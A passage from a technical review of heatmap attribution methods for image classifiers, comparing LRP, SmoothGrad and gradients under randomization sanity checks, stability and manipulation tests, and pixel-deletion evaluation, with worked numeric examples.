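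The main drawback is that someone has to adopt the design before or during training. A hospital that already owns an ordinary classifier would have to replace or retrain it, then check that the new network is as accurate as the old one. LRP and SmoothGrad work with the hospital's existing classifier.

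## Whether the map depends on the trained weights and the chosen class

A hospital can learn something about its classifier from a heatmap only if a classifier that had learned something else would have produced a different heatmap. Researchers check this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, or by computing the map for another class, and measuring how much the map changes. Critics have attacked LRP on this point more than any other, though the strongest evidence concerns only some of its rules.

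### The randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, worried that researchers judged attribution methods by how good the maps looked. They compared several methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Its output looked very much like some of the maps.

Their randomization test has four steps:

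1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which outputs the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They ran the test on Inception v3, which they randomized in 17 stages, and on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

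They measured how similar two maps were with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They computed it once with signed scores and once with their absolute values. For the ImageNet photographs, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, spread and pattern of two maps in small patches, and a measure that compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

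In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomizing the weights, then trained networks until each had memorized the labels of more than 95% of the training images. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so a map that reflects the relationship between images and labels should look different from the map for a network trained on the true labels.

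| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad | No separate verdict in the text | Changes substantially |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still looks plausible |

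Adebayo and colleagues list plain gradients and Grad-CAM as passing the test, and Guided Backpropagation as failing it. SmoothGrad should in principle pass, because the gradients it averages all depend on the weights.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept Guided Backpropagation's maps identical when the layers near the image were randomized. When they ran the test themselves and randomized only the last layer, the maps stayed the same. The method still fails the test, but its maps depend more on the weights than the original figures suggested.

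Adebayo and colleagues ran LRP only in an appendix, using the epsilon rule on MNIST. In the main text, they treat that rule as an approximation of gradient times input. They did not test z-plus, the alpha-beta rule or any composite, so their results provide almost no evidence about the versions of LRP that people mostly use on photographs.

### Why the object stays visible

The results for gradient times input also apply to LRP-0, since the two are equal in a ReLU network. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation between the original map and the new one fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still recognizable after several stages of randomization.

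The outline comes from multiplying by the image. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random numbers instead of a gradient, and the structure of the image still dominated the result. The effect is strongest on handwritten digits. Most pixels in those images are black, with a value of zero, so their scores are zero and the digit stands out whatever the weights are.

The gradients of an untrained network can also show edges. One example is a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform area they are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout that area. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

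LRP-0 therefore depends on the trained weights, but a person looking at its map may not notice when those weights have been randomized. Sundararajan and Taly made a similar point in defence of Integrated Gradients, which passes the test when one compares signed scores. Displaying only absolute values removes the signs, the part of these maps that responds most to the weights.

### Averages of averages

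Sixt and colleagues found a more serious problem in the rules that pass down only positive relevance. Under z-plus, the shares of a neuron's relevance that go to its inputs are never negative and add up to 1. So if we trace one unit of relevance from a neuron down to the pixels, the map we get is a weighted average of the maps of the neurons below it. Those maps are weighted averages of the maps one layer further down. After enough layers of averaging, every neuron at the top has nearly the same map.

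An example with two pixels and two neurons in each layer shows how quickly this happens. Each matrix below gives the shares for one layer, with a semicolon between the rows. The first column shows how the first upper neuron divides its relevance, and the second column shows the same for the second.

- Top layer: A₃ = [0.8 0.3; 0.2 0.7]
- Middle layer: A₂ = [0.6 0.2; 0.4 0.8]
- Bottom layer: A₁ = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

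Suppose the two upper neurons are the outputs for "cat" and "dog", each with a relevance of 1.

| | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Difference in the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the class scores | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| After A₃ | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.5 |
| After A₂ | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.32, 0.68) | 0.2 |
| After A₁, at the pixels | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.06 |

The two classes start with no overlap, but after three layers their maps differ by only 6 percentage points. These maps are the columns of the product A₁A₂A₃. If one were a multiple of the other, the product would have rank one, and every class would give the same map apart from its overall strength and sign.

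The same arithmetic explains the failure in the randomization test. Together, A₂ and A₁ give the first pixel 58% of the relevance that reaches the first neuron below the top layer and 46% of the relevance that reaches the second. The first pixel therefore ends up with between 46% and 58% of the total for any non-negative shares in A₃, so the top layer, which distinguishes cat from dog, can barely change the map.

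Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one under fairly general conditions. The matrices must converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. For non-negative columns, the second condition means that every two neurons share at least one input. The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix never increases this angle, and the conditions ensure that it shrinks to zero.

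Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the theorem alone can't show how far the maps have converged. In a simulation with random positive matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the columns of the product were identical to within the computer's precision after seven multiplications.

Negative shares can prevent this. In the small network from the LRP-0 example, one hidden neuron passed a third of its relevance to the first pixel, and the other passed three times its own. These shares differ by 2.67, so passing through that layer widens a difference between two classes. Under z-plus the shares are 0.33 and 1, which differ by only 0.67, so the difference between the classes shrinks.

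### Which rules converge

To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers, propagated them down to the image, and repeated this with new random numbers. They computed the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using 200 images for each network.

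Every modified backward pass tested, except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, reached a similarity of at least 0.99, though one alpha-beta setting converged less strongly on VGG-16. For z-plus, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

| Method | Does it converge? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Z-plus | Yes, among the fastest | Theorem and measurement |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes | Measurement |
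| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 | Measurement |
| LRP-0 | No | Measurement; equals gradient times input |
| LRP-epsilon, small ε | Probably not | Nearly equal to LRP-0 |
| LRP-gamma | More as γ grows | Approaches z-plus; not measured here |
| SmoothGrad | No | Averages ordinary gradients |

Raising α and β far enough stops the convergence, but it also makes the maps noisy, which is the problem the rule was supposed to solve.

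Evidence about the cause comes from DeepLIFT, which also treats positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other as they pass back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted.

In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the similarity separately at each location. A value of 0.99 therefore means that the upper layers can't change the detail at a location, but they may still make one part of the image brighter than another. Convergence across the whole image is slower because neurons that cover distant parts of the image share few or no inputs.

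The weight-independent bounds in the 2025 analysis by Binder and colleagues showed that the rank-one argument is not the only explanation for this behaviour. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) attributes the behaviour to an alignment between the backward signal and the image, which some changes to the weights would destroy. On VGG-16, it found that maps for strong and weak activations differed notably in the layers near the image. The rank-one argument also allows for differences there, because few matrices lie between those layers and the pixels, so this finding doesn't favour either explanation.

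### Two classes in one picture

If the top layer hardly affects the map, neither does the choice of class. Users noticed this before anyone had explained it. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied LRP to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using the box rule at the pixels and z-plus everywhere else. They made one map for each of the network's top three classes, and a fourth map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps of each image were almost identical, all showing the same foreground objects.

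Sixt and colleagues measured this by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. When they used z-plus on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph, the two maps were indistinguishable by eye.

Gu and colleagues blamed the ReLUs and the pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small area. The forward pass determines which neurons are on, and only those neurons can receive relevance, whichever class is chosen. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and I think they are right. Ordinary gradients go through the same ReLUs and pooling layers, but their maps change with the class.

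Gu and colleagues' remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a second map from the first. To explain "zebra", it computes the usual map R, and then a map R′ for "not zebra", which starts with the same total relevance. The result is

R (contrastive) = max(0, R − R′)

They build "not zebra" either by dividing the relevance equally among all the other classes or by reversing the signs of the weights leading to the zebra output. Subtracting the "not zebra" map from the zebra map removes whatever the two have in common.

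In the example with the matrices, "not cat" is "dog". The contrastive map for "cat" is (0.06, 0), and the one for "dog" is (0, 0.06). The two maps are now completely different, but they contain only the small remainder left after three rounds of averaging. Another layer would shrink it further, and rescaling the colours for display would hide how small it is. Gu and colleagues report that contrastive LRP was better than ordinary LRP at pointing to the right object. Sixt and colleagues reply that it does not remove the underlying convergence.

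Composites intervene earlier, by keeping the negative evidence in the top layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues demonstrate this with VGG-16 on a photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog. With z-plus in every layer, the maps for the two animals highlighted the same areas. The composite separated them and marked each animal as evidence against the other's class. The network was the same in both cases and clearly distinguished between the animals, which is good evidence that the z-plus rule caused the overlap.

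LRP-0 doesn't converge, and its maps differ between classes. But much of the difference is speckle that a person can't easily read, so LRP-0 on its own separated the animals poorly.

Sixt and colleagues also ran the randomization test on composites. On VGG-16 the maps changed mainly in the brightness of whole areas, not in the detail within them. That may be enough to tell which animal the network relied on, but it isn't enough to tell whether it relied on the ears or the fur.

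The composites did not solve the problem at all on ResNet-50. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers at the top, whereas ResNet-50 has one, and below it a layer that averages over all locations. In the backward pass, the averaging layer sends the same signal to every location of a 7 × 7 grid. The convolutional layers it reaches next use 3 × 3 filters, and a few of these are enough to mix the whole grid. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had measured the benefit of composites only on VGG-16 and CaffeNet, which also has three fully connected layers, so their results don't show that the same composites work on ResNet-50.

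### What remains after randomization

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied in defense of LRP, which several of them had helped to develop. They started from a conflict between two kinds of test. In the first, they blurred the regions each method highlighted and measured the effect on the predictions of ResNet-50 and two other CNNs. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better on this test than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the randomization test, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did worse than those three methods. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad.

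Their first explanation is that randomizing the top layers of a network changes less than it seems to. If the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, don't respond to the surface of a lake, then no layer above them can respond to it either, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after the randomization, so the two maps will be partly alike.

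Binder and colleagues illustrated this by keeping the first twelve layers of VGG-16 and randomizing the rest five times. Every map made with a composite that used the gamma rule in the convolutional layers left the lake and the grass blank and still showed the outlines of a fish and a person's fingers.

Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a neuron has two equal-sized groups of inputs, with each strong input ten times as large as each weak one. If we draw the neuron's weights at random around zero and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. The regions that excited the lower layers most will therefore usually dominate the output of the random network too. With a hundred weak inputs for every strong one, however, the probability rises to 25%. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities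 from the activations of three trained networks and found them fairly low.

Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry a layer's input past the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The LRP maps barely changed, as one would want from faithful maps of a network that had barely changed. They also split each map into the relevance that went through the skip connection and the relevance that went through the random weights, and found that only the second part changed much.

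These arguments show that we can't expect a similarity of zero, and that a low score isn't automatically better than a moderate one. They don't explain the rank-one result, because choosing a different class doesn't change the weights, so what survives randomization is irrelevant. Some overlap between the cat and dog maps is still reasonable because both classes use the same lower layers, but the maps shouldn't be nearly identical when a composite can separate the two animals in the same network.

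### Noise that passes

Binder and colleagues' other objection concerns the similarity measures, which favour noisy maps. In each patch, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor tiny. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, nothing scores lower than this. They show that rank correlation and the mean squared difference between maps have the same weakness.

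Suppose a method's map is the sum of a fixed pattern, which doesn't depend on the weights, and speckle that is different for every set of weights. Without speckle, the maps before and after randomization have a correlation of 1. The correlation falls to 0.5 if the speckle has the same variance as the pattern, and to 0.1 if it has nine times the variance. The noisiest map looks the most sensitive to the weights, even though the pattern doesn't depend on them in any of the three cases.

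Shattered gradients behave much like this speckle. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test favors plain gradients and gradient times input, and that it favors SmoothGrad less because averaging removes some of the noise. SmoothGrad's advantage therefore shrinks as averaging removes more of the noise.

They don't dispute that changing a network's weights should change its explanation. They propose using the test only to establish whether randomization affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest leaving out pixels that the lower layers don't respond to and relevance that goes through skip connections, but concede that these changes would have to be tailored to each type of network.

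Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed more general fixes in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024). One version of their test averages each map over noisy copies of the image before comparing, to reduce the effect of speckle. The other replaces the similarity measure with a check on whether the map becomes more complex when the whole network is randomized. A method whose maps are already noisy gains nothing from this, because they can't become much more complex. But it is questionable to assume that a random network should have a more complex map, since even a random filter can produce a tidy outline of the object.

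Yona and Greenfeld changed the task instead in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), using images containing two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the experimenters knew which object determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This test gave no reason to prefer either method.

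This result is compatible with the earlier failure of Guided Backpropagation because the networks for digits and shapes learned different weights in all their layers, including those near the image. A method can respond to these differences without responding to a change in the last layer alone. Whether a method passes therefore depends on which weights the experimenter changes and on what the images contain.

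### Reading a pass or a failure

Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is faithful. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and the class number, then display the output as a heatmap. Its maps would change completely whenever the weights or class changed, so they would pass every version of the test that relies on similarity, yet they would contain no information about the image. SmoothGrad's good results rule out one defect, but they don't establish whether the pixels it highlights are the ones that mattered.

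A failure is more informative than a pass, provided that the randomization changed what the network does. If a map stays the same when the last layer is random, it can't explain why the network chose one class over another, because that layer determines the choice. This rules out using z-plus in every layer for that purpose. It doesn't count against LRP-0, and it counts against composites only to the extent that they fail on the network being explained.

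A map that fails these tests can still be useful for other purposes. Sixt and colleagues mention a study that used z-plus to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They suggest that the defect may matter less there, because local features are enough to predict the disease and the scans contain no second object to confuse it with. Even so, if the map looks the same for "disease" and "no disease", a doctor can't tell which of the two a highlighted region supports.

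Users can check whether the map depends on the chosen class by computing a second map for another class to which their network also assigns a high probability. This takes one more backward pass with LRP or a plain gradient, and one for each noisy copy with SmoothGrad. If the two maps are nearly the same, neither explains the network's score for its particular class.

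## Whether the map stays stable under small changes

An attribution map should change with the trained weights and the chosen class, but not with details that don't affect the classifier's output. If a hospital takes two nearly identical X-rays of a patient and the classifier gives both the same score, a doctor would expect nearly the same heatmap for both. Researchers have tested this by altering images very slightly, by shifting the pixel values while adjusting the network so that its output stays the same, and by varying the attribution method's settings.

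### Max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure stability by the largest change in the map that a small change to the image can cause. If M(x) is the map for image x, and r is the largest change allowed, then

max-sensitivity(x) = max ‖M(y) − M(x)‖, over all images y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

In practice, they try random images within this radius and keep the largest difference, so the estimate can miss the worst case.

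For a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 and no bias, at an input of 0.01 and a perturbation radius r of 0.02, the plain gradient has a max-sensitivity of 1, while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 has a max-sensitivity of 0.04.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of an averaged map is at most the original map's max-sensitivity averaged over the noisy copies. Moving the image moves every noisy copy by the same amount, and most copies aren't near a point where the gradient jumps. In the example, a move of 0.02 can switch the neuron on or off in only 8% of the copies, so the theorem limits the averaged map's max-sensitivity to 0.08.

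SmoothGrad doesn't guarantee a more stable map for every image. At an input of 0.1, a move of 0.02 leaves the plain gradient at 1 but changes the SmoothGrad value by about 0.04. Averaging spreads each large jump over many inputs, including some where the original map was stable.

The table gives some of the measured max-sensitivities. The values for "gradient times difference" come from multiplying the gradient by the difference between the image and its baseline.

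| | Original map | Averaged over noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Gradient times difference, MNIST | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times difference, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Gradient times difference, ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.48 |

Averaging made most maps much more stable but made no difference in the third row, so Yeh and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say it helped every method on every dataset. They did not test LRP. The closest method they tested is gradient times difference, which equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network when the baseline is zero.

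### Images altered to change the map

Random sampling is unlikely to find the most damaging changes, so Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for them. They took 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small CNN, classified correctly. They adjusted each photograph in up to 300 steps to change its map as much as possible, while keeping the predicted label and limiting how much any pixel value could change. In one example, the network still labelled the photograph a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

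Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks worked on plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate. Even random changes of the same size left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. This measure overstates the instability because a highlight that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss. The random changes hardly affected the overall shape of the maps, but the attacks visibly moved the highlights. Ghorbani and colleagues also successfully attacked deep Taylor decomposition in a smaller test of 100 images, but they did not test SmoothGrad.

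Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the entire map in advance. Given a target map T, they searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

‖M(x′) − T‖² + c‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where g is the network's output for all classes and c is a constant. The first term pulls the map toward the target, and the second keeps the output the same. They could give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, or produce a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked six attribution methods on VGG-16, using 100 images for each. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals and kept their labels, and the network's output typically changed by only about 0.001.

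LRP, one of the six methods, used z-plus in the hidden layers and the box rule at the pixels, and its maps were also easy to manipulate. Z-plus keeps each pixel's share of the relevance between 0 and 1, but this doesn't determine which pixels get the large shares. It also avoids the sudden jumps of LRP-0, but a map without jumps can still change steeply. Dombrowski and colleagues report close matches to the target for all six methods and don't rank them, so their experiment gives no reason to think LRP is safer than gradients.

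### Why tiny changes can have large effects

All images with the same class score form a surface in the space of possible images, like a contour line joining places of equal height. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the score unchanged but changes the gradient's direction. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that this change in direction is at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled along it.

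In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, where the curvature is infinite. Replacing each ReLU with a softplus function rounds off the creases:

softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus is almost the same function as a ReLU when β is large, and it bends more gently as β decreases. The upper bound on the curvature is proportional to β. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the ReLU network for classification but computing the map from a copy that uses softplus with a β of about 1.

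For a single neuron, replacing ReLU with softplus provably gives the same gradient as SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the input and nearly Gaussian noise. If the neuron's weights have length 1, the matching noise level σ is about 1.74/β. For example, at an input of 0.1, the softplus gradient with β = 8.7 is 0.70, and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives 0.69. In deep networks, the two methods have been observed to give similar results, but the proof doesn't cover this case. Softplus needs only one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy.

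Using softplus activations and averaging over noisy copies of the image both recovered the original maps from the altered images, for LRP as well as for gradients. Both also made new attacks much harder, even when the attacker knew about the smoothing. The theorem about curvature covers only gradients, so the evidence that smoothing protects LRP is experimental. The softplus copy also isn't the network that makes the decisions. SmoothGrad can be defended as a summary of the original classifier's outputs, but that defense doesn't apply to softplus in a deep network.

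Ghorbani and colleagues point to a second cause, the large number of pixels. Suppose a neuron's weights are equal in size and form a vector of length 1. Changing each of d pixel values by ε in the right direction changes the neuron's input by ε√d. This is 388ε for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, but only 55ε for one of 32 by 32. With a single neuron, such a change only rescales the gradient map, so changing the pattern takes several neurons. But the calculation fits their finding that the maps for CIFAR-10's small images were harder to manipulate.

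### Altering the network instead of the image

Someone who controls the network can also retrain it to produce different maps. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) did this with networks that detect disease in chest X-rays. They trained one version of each network so that its map would fall inside the area radiologists had marked, and another so that its map would fall outside. The table shows how much the share of the map inside that area differed between the two versions. A larger number means the map was easier to move.

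| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | LRP-epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 (a CNN) | 0.033 | 0.060 | −0.002 |
| Vision transformer | 0.080 | 0.096 | 0.005 |
| Swin (a vision transformer) | 0.069 | 0.094 | −0.005 |

SmoothGrad's maps moved the most and LRP's hardly moved. This is a rare comparison of the two methods on the same networks, but LRP's result could mean that the training procedure worked badly with LRP, not that LRP is more trustworthy. After training intended to move LRP's maps outward, the first vision transformer could no longer tell diseased from healthy X-rays better than chance. LRP's maps may be too stable if they stay in place while the classifier loses its ability to diagnose.

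### Shifting every pixel value

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues add the same constant to every input and adjust the network's first-layer bias so that the output doesn't change. They argue that a reliable map shouldn't change either, a requirement they call input invariance, and they find that several methods don't meet it.

The linear classifier S = 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 shows why. Subtracting 1 from both pixels makes black −1 and white 0. To keep S the same, the bias must then rise by 3 + 1 = 4, to 4.5.

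| | Original classifier | Shifted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 0.1, 0.8 | −0.9, −0.2 |
| Class score | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | 0.3, 0.8 | −2.7, −0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline zero | 0.3, 0.8 | −2.7, −0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline black | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.8 |
| LRP, box rule | 0.44, 1.16 | 0.44, 1.16 |

The gradient depends only on the weights here, so it doesn't change. Gradient times input and LRP-0 treat zero as the absence of information, and the shift changes zero from black to white, so their maps change. Integrated Gradients and the box rule give the same map if the user shifts the baseline or the pixel limits along with the image.

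In a deep network, the corrected bias cancels the shift in the first layer, so every hidden neuron has the same output. LRP therefore assigns the hidden neurons the same relevance, and only the rule used at the pixels can change the map. A composite passes with the box rule or the flat rule at the pixels, but generally fails with LRP-0 there.

SmoothGrad responds to the shift in the same way as the map it averages. The shift doesn't change the gradient of any noisy copy, so it doesn't change the average gradient. But it does change gradient times input and LRP-0 for every copy, so it changes their averages too. In the linear example, the average again goes from (0.3, 0.8) to (−2.7, −0.2), regardless of the number of copies.

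The two versions of the contribution map differ because one compares the image with black and the other with white. This difference is defensible if the user chose the baseline, but not if the baseline is a side effect of how the software stores pixels. In that case, two hospitals with equivalent classifiers could get opposite signs for the same pixel of the same X-ray.

### Noise levels, sample counts and propagation rules

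SmoothGrad's settings can change its map even if the image and the network stay the same. For the ReLU neuron at an input of 0.1, SmoothGrad gives 0.84 with σ = 0.1, 0.69 with σ = 0.2 and 0.60 with σ = 0.4. Changing σ can even reverse the sign of the result, as it did for the single-pixel network B.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, in *SAM*, tested SmoothGrad's settings on 1,735 ImageNet photographs with GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They compared maps from 50 noisy copies with maps from 100 to 800 copies. The maps could look stable even when their pixel values varied. They also found the maps highly sensitive to the noise level.

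LIME and a method that searches for an informative blur mask both gave different maps when tested with different random seeds, which determine the random numbers a program draws. The test did not include SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad's sampling error implies some variation between seeds too.

LRP uses no random numbers, so repeating it with the same settings gives the same map. But the user has to choose a rule for each layer, and often a value of γ or ε, and changing the rule alone can change whether a pixel counts for or against the class. Averaging more noisy copies reduces SmoothGrad's sampling error, but more computation can't show which σ or which LRP rule is right. A choice of σ is at least easier to justify than a choice of γ, because σ sets the size of the pixel changes that the map describes and γ has no comparably direct meaning.

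### Stable maps can be wrong

Stability can't be the only goal, because a program that displays the same heatmap for every image has a max-sensitivity of zero, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. A faithful map of an unstable classifier should also be unstable. Ghorbani and colleagues use this point to defend the gradient against their own attacks. They argue that the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity before and after an attack alters the image, and that the fragility lies in the network.

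This defence is correct about sensitivity to very small changes. But a description that holds only for invisible changes doesn't show what would happen if a visible patch were missing, which is what the doctor wants to know.

Yeh and colleagues argue that moderate averaging can improve stability and faithfulness together. Their measure of unfaithfulness, infidelity, is the average squared error when someone uses the map to predict how the class score changes:

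infidelity = E[(I · M(x) − (S(x) − S(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change to the image. On MNIST, averaging reduced the infidelity of gradient maps from 4.12 to 1.84, but that test used large changes, which replaced the image with a noisy baseline. Yeh and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient has the lowest possible infidelity when the changes are tiny and affect one pixel at a time.

Valle, Pimentel and Veloso (2020), in *Assessing the Reliability of Visual Explanations of Deep Models with Adversarial Perturbations*, got the opposite result. They changed each pixel in proportion to its score and measured how large the change had to be to alter the label. They repeated this with the scores inverted, so that the least relevant pixels changed most, and subtracted the first result from the second. A good map should give a large difference. On VGG-16, the median difference was 81 for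 the gradient, 41 for LRP-epsilon and 16 for SmoothGrad.

The test probably favours the gradient, because Valle and colleagues used the gradient's sign to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel. It also searches for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas the infidelity test used large changes, so the two results are compatible. Averaging makes a map better at describing large changes and worse at describing small ones.

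Too much smoothing might also hide differences between classifiers. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps for an ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. For one photograph, the similarity (SSIM) between the two maps rose from 0.52 without averaging to 0.74 when SmoothGrad averaged over 800 noisy copies. They warn that this could mislead users. But speckle lowers the similarity of any two maps, so removing it may also have revealed a real similarity between the networks.

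### Training a steadier network

If the instability comes from the network, the most direct remedy is to train a different one. In adversarial training, the network learns to classify images correctly even when they have been altered to cause mistakes. Bansal and colleagues found that gradient maps from networks trained this way changed much less when they added noise to the image. For a photograph of a goblet, the similarity between the maps with and without noise was 0.81 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0.47 for the ordinary one. However, adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 56%.

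In 2026, Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training again made gradient maps steadier under noise but worsened their relative output stability. This measure compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores, and lower values are better. They tried to correct the worsening by adding a block near the start of the network that blurs the outputs of the early layers.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
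|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Imagenette, output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Blurring restored some of the lost stability, though very little on CIFAR-10, and the maps were still less stable by this measure than those from ordinary training. With a median filter, the maps were more stable than those from ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette, but not on CIFAR-10. Part of the original loss of stability may come from the measure itself. Adversarial training makes the class scores change less, so the ratio can rise even if the map also changes less.

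Bhusal and colleagues tested plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, but not SmoothGrad or LRP. Their networks with blurring were also 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones, which would be a large loss for a hospital to accept in exchange for steadier heatmaps.

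## Whether deleting the highlighted pixels changes the prediction

A stable map can still highlight the wrong pixels. The most direct check is to delete the map's highest-ranked pixels and see whether the prediction changes. Researchers have used this test on thousands of images to rank attribution methods, but their rankings conflict, often because of seemingly minor choices, such as the colour that covers the deleted pixels.

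### The deletion test

The test, also known as pixel flipping, has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution map for an image and rank the pixels, or small blocks of pixels, from highest to lowest score.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixel with a fill value, such as black, the average colour or random noise.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the class score.
4. Continue down the ranking without restoring earlier pixels, and plot the score against the number of deletions.

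Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, summarise the curve by the average fall in the class score, which they call the AOPC (area over the perturbation curve):

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ (S(x⁽⁰⁾) − S(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k from 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k deletions. AOPC is an average over many images, and higher is better. Other researchers report the area under the curve, where lower is better. The test can also delete the least relevant pixels first. With a good map, the class score then stays high for as long as possible.

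A dog detector with four pixels shows how much the details matter. Pixels 1 and 2 are white ears, pixel 3 is a white muzzle and pixel 4 is a black nose. The class score is

S = 2 · max(x₁, x₂) + x₃ − x₄

so one ear is as good as two. With black as 0 and white as 1, the image is (1, 1, 1, 0) and S is 3. Map A ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4. Map B ranks them 1, 3, 4, 2, which puts the spare ear last.

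| Test | Scores after each deletion, map A | Scores after each deletion, map B | AOPC, map A | AOPC, map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill, most relevant first | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | A |
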